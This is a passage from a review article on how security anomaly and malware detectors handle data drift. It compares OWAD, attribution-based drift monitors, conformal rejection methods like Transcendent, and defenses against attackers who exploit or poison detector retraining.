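If 20% of the old normal samples score below 0.92, a raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.2. OWAD fits a rising curve of straight segments to these values, so it can convert new scores while keeping their order. This needs no examples of attacks and makes shifts easier to see. In tests on both network traffic and system logs, a shift between two periods that Han and colleagues treated as different showed up only in the calibrated scores.

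OWAD then sorts the calibrated scores of each batch into five bins and measures the difference between the two histograms with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(bin) log [P(bin) / Q(bin)]

P is the old histogram and Q the new one. The bins are chosen so that each holds about 20% of the old samples. If the new shares are 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.20. OWAD uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference this large. It mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates the divergence, repeating this 1,000 times. If 10 of the 1,000 random splits give a divergence of at least 0.20, the p-value is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.011. OWAD reports a shift when the p-value is below 0.05.

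Nobody has checked the new batch yet, so it may contain attacks. A low p-value means that the detector's scores have changed, which either a software update or a large enough attack could cause.

Next, OWAD looks for a small set of samples that accounts for the change. It tries to rebuild the new histogram from a mixture of old and new samples, giving every sample a weight between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep). It minimises

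mismatch with the new histogram + λ₁ × labelling cost + λ₂ × indecision

OWAD again measures the mismatch as a KL divergence, but with many more bins. The labelling effort term rises when OWAD drops an old sample, which people have already checked, or keeps a new one, which they have not. The indecision term pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. OWAD also adds any new sample whose score lies outside the old range. The explanation therefore consists of examples rather than features. The selected new samples represent behaviour that may have become normal, and the discarded old ones represent behaviour that is no longer normal.

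Analysts then label the selected new samples and remove the attacks. If they confirm that normal behaviour has changed, OWAD updates the detector using

new loss = ordinary training loss + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is one of the detector's internal parameters before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards. Ωᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affects the detector's output on old samples, with each sample counted according to its weight from the previous step. Changing a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum if Ωᵢ is 10, but only 0.001 if Ωᵢ is 0.1. The update therefore preserves what the detector knows about behaviour that is still normal, while letting it forget the rest.

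Han and colleagues tested this on 214 days of supercomputer logs, with analysts' labels for at most 30% of the new samples. One update reduced false alarms in that period from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Two periods later, the updated detector raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, compared with 6,585 and 39 without the update. The small drop in misses matters because a detector can reduce false alarms just by flagging fewer events. An adapted version of the system from *Transcending Transcend* cut false alarms almost as much in the first period, but missed 552 anomalies.

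OWAD did much worse on the company traffic that Zha and colleagues collected. After adaptation, it detected only 6% of the attacks in the later traffic and 11% of those in the earlier traffic. Zha and colleagues have a rival system, and they may have set OWAD up less well than its designers would. Still, the gap is large enough that OWAD's success on supercomputer logs may not carry over to every network.

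### Eighteen weeks on a power grid

The public datasets cover long periods but contain little information about why behaviour changed, so Han and colleagues also tested OWAD with a company that runs part of China's electricity grid. From October 2021 to February 2022, they collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices, including servers and workstations in the system that controls the grid. Each device had its own detector, and an analyst checked the alarms. They report three devices in detail and say that the others behaved like one of these.

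| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after update in week 9 | Cause of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update, since OWAD found no shift | None |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 | Large change in the number of users and in file-transfer use |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 | System update that changed the order in which services ran |

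OWAD's explanations helped people find these causes, but OWAD did not identify them itself. On Device B, a business platform, the selected samples were regular records of how much data the device sent and received. The analysts traced the gradual shift to the platform's users and their use of FTP, a file-transfer service. On Device C, the samples concerned the order of processes and services. That shift was sudden and began around week 9, when a system update and reboot changed the order. The team also found smaller causes, such as operators who started a service legitimately and forgot to close it.

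This is probably the best evidence for the normality view, because people who knew the system identified the causes, which were ordinary on the two devices that shifted. It also suggests that timing can be as useful as the model's explanation. An analyst who knows that Device C was updated in week 9 has a good reason to suspect the update. Zha and colleagues similarly argue that large shifts usually follow business changes or system migrations that operators can foresee.

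The deployment provides less evidence about safety, because Han and colleagues had no record of real attacks on these devices and so counted only false alarms. These fell from 1,678 to 154 on Device B after the detector was updated, but nobody knows whether it also missed more attacks.

On device A, false alarms rose from 14 to 79, yet the test found no shift (p = 0.257). This is probably because false alarms come from the extreme end of the scores, while each of OWAD's five bins covers about a fifth of the old data. A few dozen extra alarms among many thousands of log entries would hardly change the histogram. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that the detector still works as before.

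### Watching the attributions instead

OWAD monitors the detector's scores, while other systems monitor its inputs or the attributions that connect inputs to scores. Suppose an anomaly score is the sum of 0.3 from packet size and 0.1 from connection length. After a network update, packet size contributes 0.1 and connection length 0.3. The total is still 0.4, so a monitor of scores alone would miss the change in the reasons for the score. A monitor of inputs would probably detect a change, but it would also flag changes in features that the detector ignores. A monitor of attributions would detect the changed contributions without flagging changes in the ignored features.

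Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based Model Drift Detection Applicable to Unsupervised Environments*, applied this idea to a detector of web addresses that malware generates automatically. They replaced each feature with its SHAP value, which puts all features in the same unit and gives more weight to those that influence the detector. They then used the Mahalanobis distance, which in its standard form is

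d(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here s is the row of SHAP values for a new sample, μ is the average row in the reference data, and Σ records how much the values vary and how they vary together. For a single feature, a SHAP value 0.2 above average gives a distance of 4 if the usual variation is 0.05, but only 1 if the usual variation is 0.2. More than 90% of the drifting data exceeded the alarm threshold, but that drift came from new types of address-generating malware, so the result is weak evidence about legitimate change.

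Nugraha and Bauschert, in *E2D2* (2026), tested attribution monitoring on both kinds of change. Their system summarises traffic in overlapping windows of 500 samples. For each feature j, it compares the median attribution in the current window with the median in a benign reference period:

zⱼ = (current median − reference median) / max(reference MAD, 0.05)

CADE also measures spread with MAD. By default, E2D2 averages the five largest values of |zⱼ| among 20 features to get an "Explanation Drift Intensity", or XDI. Another version uses only the largest value. E2D2 raises an alarm when XDI exceeds its median in the reference period by more than two MADs. It then lists the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 80% of the total shift.

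The tests used five network datasets: three sets of denial-of-service attacks, one of attacks on internet-connected devices and one from a 5G network. Nugraha and Bauschert simulated two legitimate changes and two changes in attacks:

| Change | How they simulated it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual infrastructure upgrade | Five features slowly doubled | 0.739 |
| Sudden change in user behaviour | Five features shifted at once | 0.809 |
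| New attack | Real attacks replaced 30% of samples | 0.757 |
| Changed attacker behaviour | Random noise added to attack samples | 0.678 |

The default version detected all four but raised about 45 false drift alarms per 100 windows without drift. A high XDI means that the attributions have changed, whatever the cause. Nugraha and Bauschert write that knowing which features changed is essential for deciding whether an update or a threat is responsible, but they didn't test whether analysts could make that decision from E2D2's lists.

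Attribution monitoring did not beat input monitoring either. The best of 48 versions of E2D2, with an added rule that raised an alarm only after three high windows in a row, reached an F1 of 0.848 with about 30 false alarms per 100 windows. A method that monitors the inputs directly reached 0.868 with about 25. Nugraha and Bauschert's adaptation of the method from Lee and colleagues reached 0.810. The E2D2 score is probably too favourable, since they chose its best version and its alarm rule using the same tests that produced the score.

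E2D2's main advantage is that its explanations are short, usually one or two features that cover about 90% of the measured shift. But these were often not the features that had been altered. In the sudden user change, E2D2 listed two features on average, so perfect choices would have given an overlap score of 0.40 with the five altered features, but it scored 0.22. It did better on the gradual upgrade, scoring 0.24 out of a possible 0.28.

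An input monitor can also give a short explanation. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a login service where the total number of failed sign-ins stays the same while one source's share of them grows from 2% to 30%. The method compares each category's share with a benign reference using a Pearson score. In the usual form of that score, each category adds (observed − expected)²/expected. With 1,000 failed sign-ins, this source would add (300 − 20)²/20 = 3,920, which would put it at the top of the list. The analyst would still have to find out whether someone was guessing passwords or a legitimate program was using an expired one.

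Drago and colleagues use attributions to decide when to retrain. Their system takes the most important features from the reference batch and the new batch, and averages the relative change in importance:

δ = average of |new importance − old importance| / max(|new importance|, |old importance|)

A feature whose importance falls from 0.4 to 0.1 contributes 0.75 to δ, and one whose importance stays the same contributes 0. A statistical test then checks whether δ changes over time. The evaluation used NSL-KDD, an older public collection of network traffic. Its test data contain new types of both benign and malicious traffic, so an alarm could reflect either.

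Monitors of this kind also cannot detect changes that leave the attributions the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trains a second classifier to distinguish old attributions from new ones, and treats success as a sign of drift. The paper acknowledges that, without labels, this method cannot detect when the correct label for a given input changes. If an intruder takes over a backup account and copies files at the same times and in the same amounts as before, the features stay the same, and so do the attributions.

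*Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (Shaer and Shami, 2024) illustrates the reverse problem. Shaer and Shami simulated an attacker who changed the readings of one of five office sensors to unusual values, then tried to identify the altered sensor from how the readings affected a neural network. They succeeded 85.77% of the time on average, identifying every attack on temperature readings but only 65% of those on carbon dioxide readings. If the method picks out carbon dioxide, the cause could be an attacker, a broken sensor or a crowded meeting.

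### An intruder in the new data

The most serious objection to this view is that an intruder may already be active while the operator collects new data, as in the earlier example of industrial sensors. Updating the detector on that data may then train it to ignore the intruder. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, describe network drift as permanent and "partly adversarial", because attackers adapt to defenders while legitimate behaviour is also changing. They prefer to choose features that stay stable over time rather than repair the detector after each shift.

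To avoid training on an intruder's activity, OWAD has people check the samples it selects before the update. New samples that it does not select stay out of training, so an intruder's activity gets in directly only if OWAD selects it and an analyst accepts it. This is a good safeguard, and the workload can be small. For one grid device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, some of them identical, and an operator took around half an hour to label and explain them. Zha and colleagues likewise found that only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3%, had drifted in a month.

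However, half an hour for 200 entries is nine seconds each, which is enough to recognise a familiar service but not to investigate an intrusion. Someone stealing data could also have caused the increase in file transfers and the change in data volume on Device B. The analysts could rule this out only by looking beyond the log entries.

OWAD may also fail to show the analyst any of the intruder's entries. It selects samples by their calibrated scores, so it doesn't distinguish between entries that have the same score but record different events. Suppose 3,000 new entries have similar scores, 10 of them come from an intruder, and OWAD selects 150 at random from the group. There is about a 60% chance that it selects none of the intruder's entries. Those entries would stay out of training, but the analyst would see only harmless examples and might conclude that the whole shift was harmless.

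Other systems have weaker safeguards. Drago and colleagues switch off their drift detector during retraining and use the last batch of that period as the new reference. The classifier learns from labels, but the reference consists of attributions for the whole batch, so attacks in that batch can become part of the detector's baseline for normal behaviour. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, keep OWAD's shift test and a modified version of its sample selection, but use the model to label the new data. Without a human check, an attack that the model labels as normal goes into the next update as a normal example. They report F1 scores up to 11.72% better than OWAD's, but in one of their tests about 98% of the later "normal" traffic was synthetic.

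Few of these papers test an attacker who tries to exploit the update. Han and colleagues leave OWAD's resistance to adversarial attacks and wrong labels to future work. Zha and colleagues exclude "adversarial drift" from their threat model, yet include attackers who imitate benign changes to avoid detection. Their experiments use ordinary attack traffic, so they do not test how the system would handle an intrusion timed to coincide with a planned software update.

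## The view that the model should abstain and leave the cause open

A third group of researchers argues that a detector should withhold any unreliable decision, whatever the cause, and pass the file to a person or another tool. Researchers call this rejection, or selective classification. Unlike the malware view and the changed-behaviour view, it doesn't start from a guess about the cause.

The case for it is best at the moment of decision. The app that scored −1 in the earlier example could have had three different histories, with identical attributions in each, so naming a cause at that point is guesswork. Whether to act on the verdict is an easier question. An operator should withhold a verdict when

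P(verdict is wrong) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of a review

If an operator would accept up to 50 reviews to avoid one wrong verdict, it should withhold any verdict with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. This threshold is the same whether drift or manipulation caused the abnormal explanation. Waiting also does little damage, because nobody has yet added the file to the benign data or to a malware family.

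The hard part of abstaining is estimating which verdicts are likely to be wrong when the data have changed. The best-known method is conformal evaluation, which *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed to detect that a malware classifier is ageing before its performance collapses. *Transcending Transcend* revised the method and named the new version Transcendent.

### Comparing a verdict with past ones

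Conformal evaluation starts with a nonconformity measure, a function that scores a file higher the less it resembles earlier files of a class. Almost any function will do, even the distance between a file's attributions and the usual ones, which Lee and colleagues used to detect drift. For Drebin's linear detector, Transcendent uses the negated distance from the decision boundary, so a file scores higher the closer it is to the boundary.

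The next step compares this number with those of calibration files, which have known labels and serve as a reference:

p(x) = share of calibration files in the predicted class that are at least as nonconforming as x

Suppose ten legitimate calibration apps have detector scores of −4.0, −3.5, −3.1, −2.8, −2.4, −2.0, −1.7, −1.2, −0.6 and −0.3, and the new app scores −1. In a linear model, an app's distance from the boundary is proportional to the size of its score, so the scores rank the apps by distance. Only the apps at −0.6 and −0.3 are at least as close to the boundary as the new one, so its p-value is 2/10, or 0.2.

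A verdict's credibility is the p-value for the class the detector chose, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If one in ten malware calibration files fits the malware class at least as badly as a new file does, the p-value for malware is 0.1, and a benign verdict on that file has a confidence of 0.9. The verdict on a file from an unseen family can have high confidence but very low credibility, because the file resembles none of the known classes. Transcendent therefore relies mainly on credibility.

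Each class has its own threshold, and the detector withholds a verdict whose credibility falls below it. The app at −1 goes to review if the benign threshold is 0.25 but keeps its benign verdict if the threshold is 0.1. Some needless reviews are unavoidable. If nothing has changed, the p-values of legitimate apps spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a threshold of 0.1 sends about a tenth of those apps to review.

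The operator sets the thresholds using calibration files on which the detector's mistakes are known. A simple threshold is the first quartile of the p-values of correct verdicts. Transcendent instead tries random combinations of thresholds and, among those that reject fewer than 15% of all files, keeps the one with the highest F1 on the accepted files. In one test, 10,000 random trials did as well as a systematic search of 1.3 million combinations. *Transcending Transcend* points out that the comparison in which CADE beat Transcend left out this thresholding step.

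### Why a probability is a poor substitute

Most classifiers already report a probability, and it would be simpler to withhold verdicts with a low one. Neural networks usually calculate it with the softmax function, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each class into

probabilityᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax uses only the differences between raw scores, so its probabilities can't show that a file fits none of the known families. A file that scores 8 for family A and 5 for family B gets a 95% probability for A, and so does a file that scores −6 and −9, which fits neither family. Unlike these probabilities, the p-values for different classes don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to 0 when a file fits none of them.

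Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and gave it files from an eighth, Tracur. The classifier put most of them in the families Vundo and Kelihos_ver1, some with a probability above 0.5. The files' p-values were close to 0 for all seven families.

Jordaney calculated those p-values from the same probabilities, so the improvement came entirely from the comparison with earlier files. If nearly all real Vundo files get a probability of at least 0.95, a file that gets 0.6 has a p-value close to 0, even though 0.6 may seem high on its own. The comparison cannot help if a file from the unseen family also gets 0.95, because its p-value will then be ordinary too.

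### Results on Android apps

Jordaney also trained Drebin's detector on about 129,000 apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps from Marvin, 4,500 of them malicious. On its own, the detector caught 1,610 of the malicious apps, or 36%. Transcend withheld 2,627 of the 9,000 verdicts, or 29%. Of these, 2,386 were for malware that the detector had missed and 241 were for legitimate apps that it had labelled correctly.

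Rejection raised the detection rate among accepted verdicts to 76% by removing missed malware from the count, but the detector still caught the same 1,610 files. Any real gain depends on what happens to the missed malware next, and that gain can be large. After retraining on the withheld files with correct labels, the detector caught 94% of the malware in a new batch, while false alarms on 4,500 legitimate apps rose from 2 to 87.

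*Transcending Transcend* reports that this test made drift easier to notice than usual because the old and new apps came from different collections. The original method was also too slow for large datasets. It retrains the classifier once for every training file, leaving that file out each time, and doing this on the newer Android data would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time.

Transcendent offers three versions that need less computation. The inductive one sets aside one part of the training data for calibration and trains on the rest. The cross-conformal one divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each calibrated on the part left out of its training, then accepts a verdict if most of the ten accept it. The approximate version is closest to the original but leaves files out in large batches instead of one by one.

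The main experiment used 232,848 legitimate and 26,387 malicious apps from one repository. The team trained and calibrated Drebin's detector on apps from 2014, then ran it without updates on apps from the next 48 months. The F1 scores below are averages over that period.

| Version | Processor time | F1 without rejection | F1 on accepted apps | F1 on rejected apps | F1 on accepted apps, using probabilities |
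|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Inductive | 11.5 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | About 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

The detector withheld an average of 26 verdicts a day. The 15% limit used in calibration would have allowed about 20, so the actual share was nearer a fifth, and it rose as the detector aged. A stricter setting kept this share below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps then fell over time.

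*Transcending Transcend* takes the F1 scores of 0 in the table to mean that every rejected verdict would have been wrong. This is true of the rejected malware but doesn't follow for legitimate apps, because F1 ignores legitimate apps that a detector labels correctly. The verdicts withheld in Jordaney's test also have an F1 of 0, although 241 of them were right. The newer collection contains only about 14 malicious apps a day, so at least about 12 of the 26 daily rejections must have been legitimate apps. Many of those verdicts were probably correct.

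The large advantage of p-values over probabilities is also a little puzzling. In a two-class linear detector, the usual probabilities rise steadily with distance from the boundary, and p-values rank the apps within each predicted class in the same order. A separate probability threshold for each class could therefore reject the same apps as the inductive version. The gap may come more from how well the search found thresholds on each scale than from any extra information in the p-values. Probabilities did much better on a collection of PDF files with little drift.

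### The exchangeability objection

P-values of this kind come from conformal prediction. If you keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε, say 5%, the resulting set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time, however bad the classifier is.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new files would not change the probability of the whole sequence. Drift breaks this assumption because apps from 2018 are a different mix from apps from 2014. Attacks break it too, because attackers choose their files based on what gets past the detector. The guarantee therefore does not hold under drift or attack, when an analyst would most want it.

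Even if a model's prediction sets were guaranteed to contain the correct label 95% of the time, its single-label verdicts could be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Suppose 1,000 files arrive, and the model gives 900 of them the set "malicious or benign", which always contains the correct label but doesn't help anyone classify the file. It gives the other 100 a single label, and 50 of those labels are wrong. The sets contain the correct label 95% of the time, but half of the single-label verdicts are wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) therefore treats the error rate of single-label sets as a separate problem.

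*Transcending Transcend* replies that conformal evaluation uses the p-values without relying on the guarantee. The ordinary classifier still makes the decision, and low credibility serves as a sign that exchangeability has failed. As evidence, the paper tests CP-Reject, an earlier system that also uses conformal prediction to choose the label. On the same Android data, CP-Reject could hardly separate good verdicts from bad ones. However, CP-Reject used a different type of classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee.

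This reply seems right about low p-values, but ordinary p-values do not rule out a change in the data. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change, even when the nonconformity measure is built with full knowledge of the old distribution.

With a distance-based measure, an attacker can make a malicious file look more typical by disguising it more thoroughly. Suppose the malware author in the earlier example adds more harmless-looking features until the score falls from −1 to −3.3. Eight of the ten calibration apps are now closer to the boundary than the file is, so its credibility rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Yang and colleagues test Transcendent against manipulated malware in their 2026 study of attacks on drift detectors.

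Methods for restoring the coverage guarantee have drawbacks. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines business data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A method that continually adjusts its error threshold restored coverage under severe shift, but its label sets became much less informative. General tests for shift flagged every task, including those where conformal prediction still worked well. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies calibration on attacked inputs, which requires the defender to anticipate roughly what the attacker will do.

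### Smaller gains in newer tests

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested rejection on more recent Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results from July 2022 to December 2024. They compared 16 ways to score confidence, four of them from Transcendent. They set each threshold using only past scores, aiming to withhold about 400 verdicts a month. Transcendent's own threshold search also needs labels.

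Transcendent's scores raised F1 on the accepted apps by 6 to 7 points. The best result was a rise from 38.4 to 45.4 out of 100, still far below the 95 in the earlier experiment. For nine of the 16 scores, rejection made F1 worse. With a neural network's plain probability as the score, F1 fell from 38.5 to 31.1.

Rejecting uncertain verdicts can lower F1 because a verdict near 50% may be a correct detection. If a detector withholds many correct detections but keeps its confident misses, the accepted verdicts contain fewer detections and nearly as many errors. Herzog and colleagues explain that the effect on F1 depends on which predicted class a score tends to mark as uncertain. Credibility compares each app with others in its own predicted class, which changes the balance of rejections between the two classes. That may explain why Transcendent improved F1 here, even though it was no better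 at ranking errors overall.

Plain probability ranked the verdicts slightly better than Transcendent did. When ranked by probability, the 400 least certain verdicts each month included 30% of the neural network's errors, compared with 27% or less for Transcendent's versions of the same network. No method reached a third, so most errors were outside the group that analysts would have seen first.

Transcendent did not slow the decline either. In the first six months, a wrong verdict from its best version had a 71% chance of looking less certain than a right one, where 50% would be random. That fell to 61% in the last six months. With the plain probability, it fell from 72% to 65%. These tests covered only natural drift, and on three older Android collections the detectors' F1 declined much less or rose.

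A detector can also learn when to abstain. *DRMD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and treats abstaining as a third action beside "malicious" and "benign", with a fixed penalty, much like the rule at the start of this section. DRMD had the highest F1 in the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, at 43.5, but abstaining raised it by only 0.1. Its most confident 1% of verdicts were wrong 13% of the time, a higher error rate than its average.

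Results on Windows malware are mixed too. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), the inductive version of conformal evaluation accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the other methods tested on the EMBER dataset, but on the UCSB dataset it accepted more wrong verdicts than a plain probability threshold did.

Abstention also needs a sound record of what is normal. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) describes a system that examined 43 snapshots of computer memory and abstained on 42. Its model of normal memory had learned from no verified clean snapshots. Abstaining was arguably right given such data, but it left the analyst with nearly all the work.

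### Where the question of cause comes back

Someone still has to decide whether a withheld file is malicious, and Jordaney leaves that decision out of scope. Passing the file to another automatic tool may not help much. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) describes an Android detector that sends uncertain apps to a sandbox, a sealed environment for running an app and monitoring its behaviour. Of 50 malicious apps sent there for automated runs, the sandbox labelled 7 malicious and 4 suspicious, and found no threat in the other 39, so an operator who trusted it would have released most of the malware.

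Supporters can reply that a human reviewer has information the detector lacked, such as who signed the file and whether the company installed an update that week. The response can also be milder than a full investigation. *Transcending Transcend* gives the example of a website that looks for fake accounts, which could ask users to prove their identity when the detector's confidence is high and to solve a simple puzzle when it is not.

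These are good replies for a single file, where a correct label is often enough, but they work less well for the system as a whole. The same paper advises operators to treat a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model is degrading, and says they can use it to trigger retraining. This advice assumes the cause is drift. If the rise comes from a poisoning attack like the one with the advertising library, retraining completes the attack.

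The cause also affects how much harm a mistake does. Missing another copy of some adware may do little harm, while missing a file built to break into one particular company could do a great deal. The rule at the start of the section works without a diagnosis only if the operator can treat these errors as roughly equal. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), another system for memory forensics, partly addresses this problem. It accepts a verdict automatically only if the verdict passes both a set of evidence rules and a conformal test, and it has a separate route for files that look especially dangerous. In the design by Alharbi and Syed, by contrast, rejection flags a file but leaves its place in the queue unchanged. A file that the model wrongly classifies as harmless would stay near the bottom, where an analyst with limited time may never reach it.

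When the model abstains, someone also has to decide what to do with the file in the meantime. A mail server, for example, has to either deliver an attachment or hold it back. Herzog and colleagues assume quarantine, which some commercial scanners already use for risky files. Quarantine in effect treats the file as hostile until an analyst clears it, while letting it run treats it as harmless.

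## The view that anomalies should be treated as hostile until cleared

Some researchers go further than quarantining single files and assume that an attacker may be behind any change in the data. They design the drift detector and the retraining process around that assumption. On this view, unusual samples stay out of the training data until someone has shown they are safe.

The main argument is that security data come from people who react to the detector. Shoppers' tastes change and factory sensors wear out, but not in response to a model's particular decisions. A malware author can check whether a detector catches a program and change the program if it does. The detector then misses the programs the attacker wants it to miss, and its past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

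A poisoned update also does much more harm than a wrong verdict on one file. Suppose a detector sees 500 malicious files a day and the operator retrains it every 30 days. If poisoning makes the new version miss an extra 5% of them, it will miss 25 more files a day, or 750 before the next update. Even if only one update in 100 were poisoned, that would average 7.5 extra missed files per update. Checking the new data before each update could therefore be worthwhile even if attacks are rare, provided the delay doesn't let through more malware than that.

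Attackers can also exploit a more trusting default. If an operator accepts any anomaly that looks like a software update, an intruder has a good reason to make an attack look like one.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe "adversarial drift" as a special kind of concept drift with three marks:

- Only the malicious class changes.
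- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker learns about that classifier before trying to evade it.
- The change aims to defeat that classifier, and it matters only if the classifier's performance drops.

The padded malware in the earlier example has all three, because only the malware changed, and its author added the advertising library to exploit this detector's tendency to classify programs that contain it as benign.

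Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that defenders, by choosing the classifier, partly control which attacks are possible. They argue that the usual advice to use as many informative features as possible, so that an attacker has more to imitate, can backfire. An attacker who learns how every useful feature affects the verdict can eventually imitate all of them. The malicious samples then have the same feature values as legitimate ones, and retraining on those features can't separate them.

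### A second model that attackers cannot see

The alternative, Predict-Detect, ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two models. The first model makes all the decisions, so an attacker can't learn from the verdicts how much the hidden second model's features matter. An attack that evades the first model should therefore often fail to evade the second, and the two will disagree more than usual.

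Predict-Detect keeps a running disagreement rate:

Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the models disagree on sample t and 0 if they agree, and λ is close to 1, so a single sample has little effect on D. The system flags possible drift when D moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value. If the models normally disagree on 4% of samples, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a rate above 7% raises an alarm. People then label the next few hundred samples. If accuracy has dropped significantly, the system confirms an attack and retrains both models.

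Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on phishing pages, mouse movements of humans and bots, handwritten digits and synthetic data. They simulated an attacker who studies the classifier and then sends only samples it is likely to accept with confidence. On average across the four datasets, a classifier that was never updated was 72% accurate over the whole stream. Predict-Detect reached 94% with labels for 2.5% of the samples, compared with 96% for a system that had every label immediately. When they simulated five attacks in a row, Predict-Detect raised five alarms on each dataset.

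They also tested an earlier monitor of their own, which tracks how many samples fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. It missed the single attack on all four datasets because the attacker had avoided that region. Abstention has the same weakness, since an operator who reviews only uncertain verdicts would miss the same samples.

Analysts can also use the hidden model to choose which samples to label. In a test on the synthetic data, 5% of the stream was malicious and analysts could label 25 of the 500 samples collected after an alarm. When half of the labels went to samples on which the models disagreed, about 12 of the 25 labeled samples were malicious and F1 was 0.84. With random selection, one was malicious and F1 was 0.66.

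Splitting the features between two models reduces accuracy somewhat. On the phishing data, a single model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two models with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. On four other security datasets, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less.

The results do not show that Predict-Detect can tell an attack from ordinary drift. The simulation drew legitimate samples from the same fixed pool throughout, so only an attack could cause a lasting rise in disagreement. In practice, a software update that changed some of the hidden features could also make the models disagree. The confirmation step does not establish the cause either, because a new malware family would also reduce accuracy.

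### Poisoning that passes for drift

Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on retraining to future work. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) start from that problem in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They describe two ways an attacker could exploit a system that adapts to drift. The attacker can use false data to imitate drift when nothing is changing, which makes the system adapt to it. The attacker can also use false data to contradict the new pattern during a real change, so that the system adapts slowly or not at all.

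They also distinguish two forms of poisoning. An instance-based attack adds separate corrupted samples, such as mislabeled ones. These don't usually cause a false drift alarm, but they can distort the response to a real change. A concept-based attack adds samples that form a consistent pattern. Methods that remove outliers tend to miss these samples because they resemble each other. This kind of attack can both cause false alarms and prevent adaptation to real changes.

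Either form can also use up the label budget. Suppose analysts can label 400 unusual files a month and a new malware family produces 300. Normally they could label the whole family. If an attacker also submits 900 odd but harmless files, and analysts choose at random, they will label only about 100 files from the family. As Korycki and Krawczyk point out, the money and time are spent even if the expert recognises every false sample. The hostile presumption is especially exposed to this problem because an attacker can exploit a promise to investigate everything unusual.

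Their own drift detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data. It rebuilds each sample's features x and label y from that description and measures the error:

R = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²]

where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt values. The detector averages this error over small batches and follows its trend. It signals drift when a statistical test finds that the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the next one.

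Two additions to the detector are meant to keep false data from changing it. One limits the influence of samples with extreme errors when the network updates. The other models noise and has a switch for each input, so it can turn off those that look corrupted. When Korycki and Krawczyk tested the additions separately, the limit helped more against instance-based attacks, and the noise model helped more against concept-based ones.

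They compared the detector with five established ones on 12 data streams, including traffic from botnets and network intrusions. Instance-based attacks gave 5% to 25% of samples a wrong label, and concept-based attacks inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 samples each. Their detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, and it still had the best average rank when only 5% to 30% of samples had labels. With the false patterns, classifiers paired with the other five detectors ended up doing worse than random guessing. This took little false data, since even 100 patterns contain only 25,000 samples, at most 2.5% of any stream in the test.

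The wrong labels were random, however, so they resemble ordinary noise more than a careful attacker's work. The detector also doesn't identify which samples came from the attacker. It learns less from rare, extreme or noisy data, on the assumption that real drift becomes more common over time while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the data. A new malware family with 250 samples might look much like one of the false patterns, and the experiments don't measure how long the detector would take to learn it.

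In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and US agencies rely on a similar idea and treat poisoned data and data drift as separate risks. According to CPO Magazine, the agencies tell operators to expect a slow loss of accuracy from drift and sharp spikes from poisoning. But one of the power-grid devices that Han and colleagues studied changed suddenly after a routine update, and a patient attacker can work slowly.

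Korycki and Krawczyk themselves reject the simplest version of this view. They write that a system that treated all new data as corrupted could not adapt to real change.

### Drift detectors under attack

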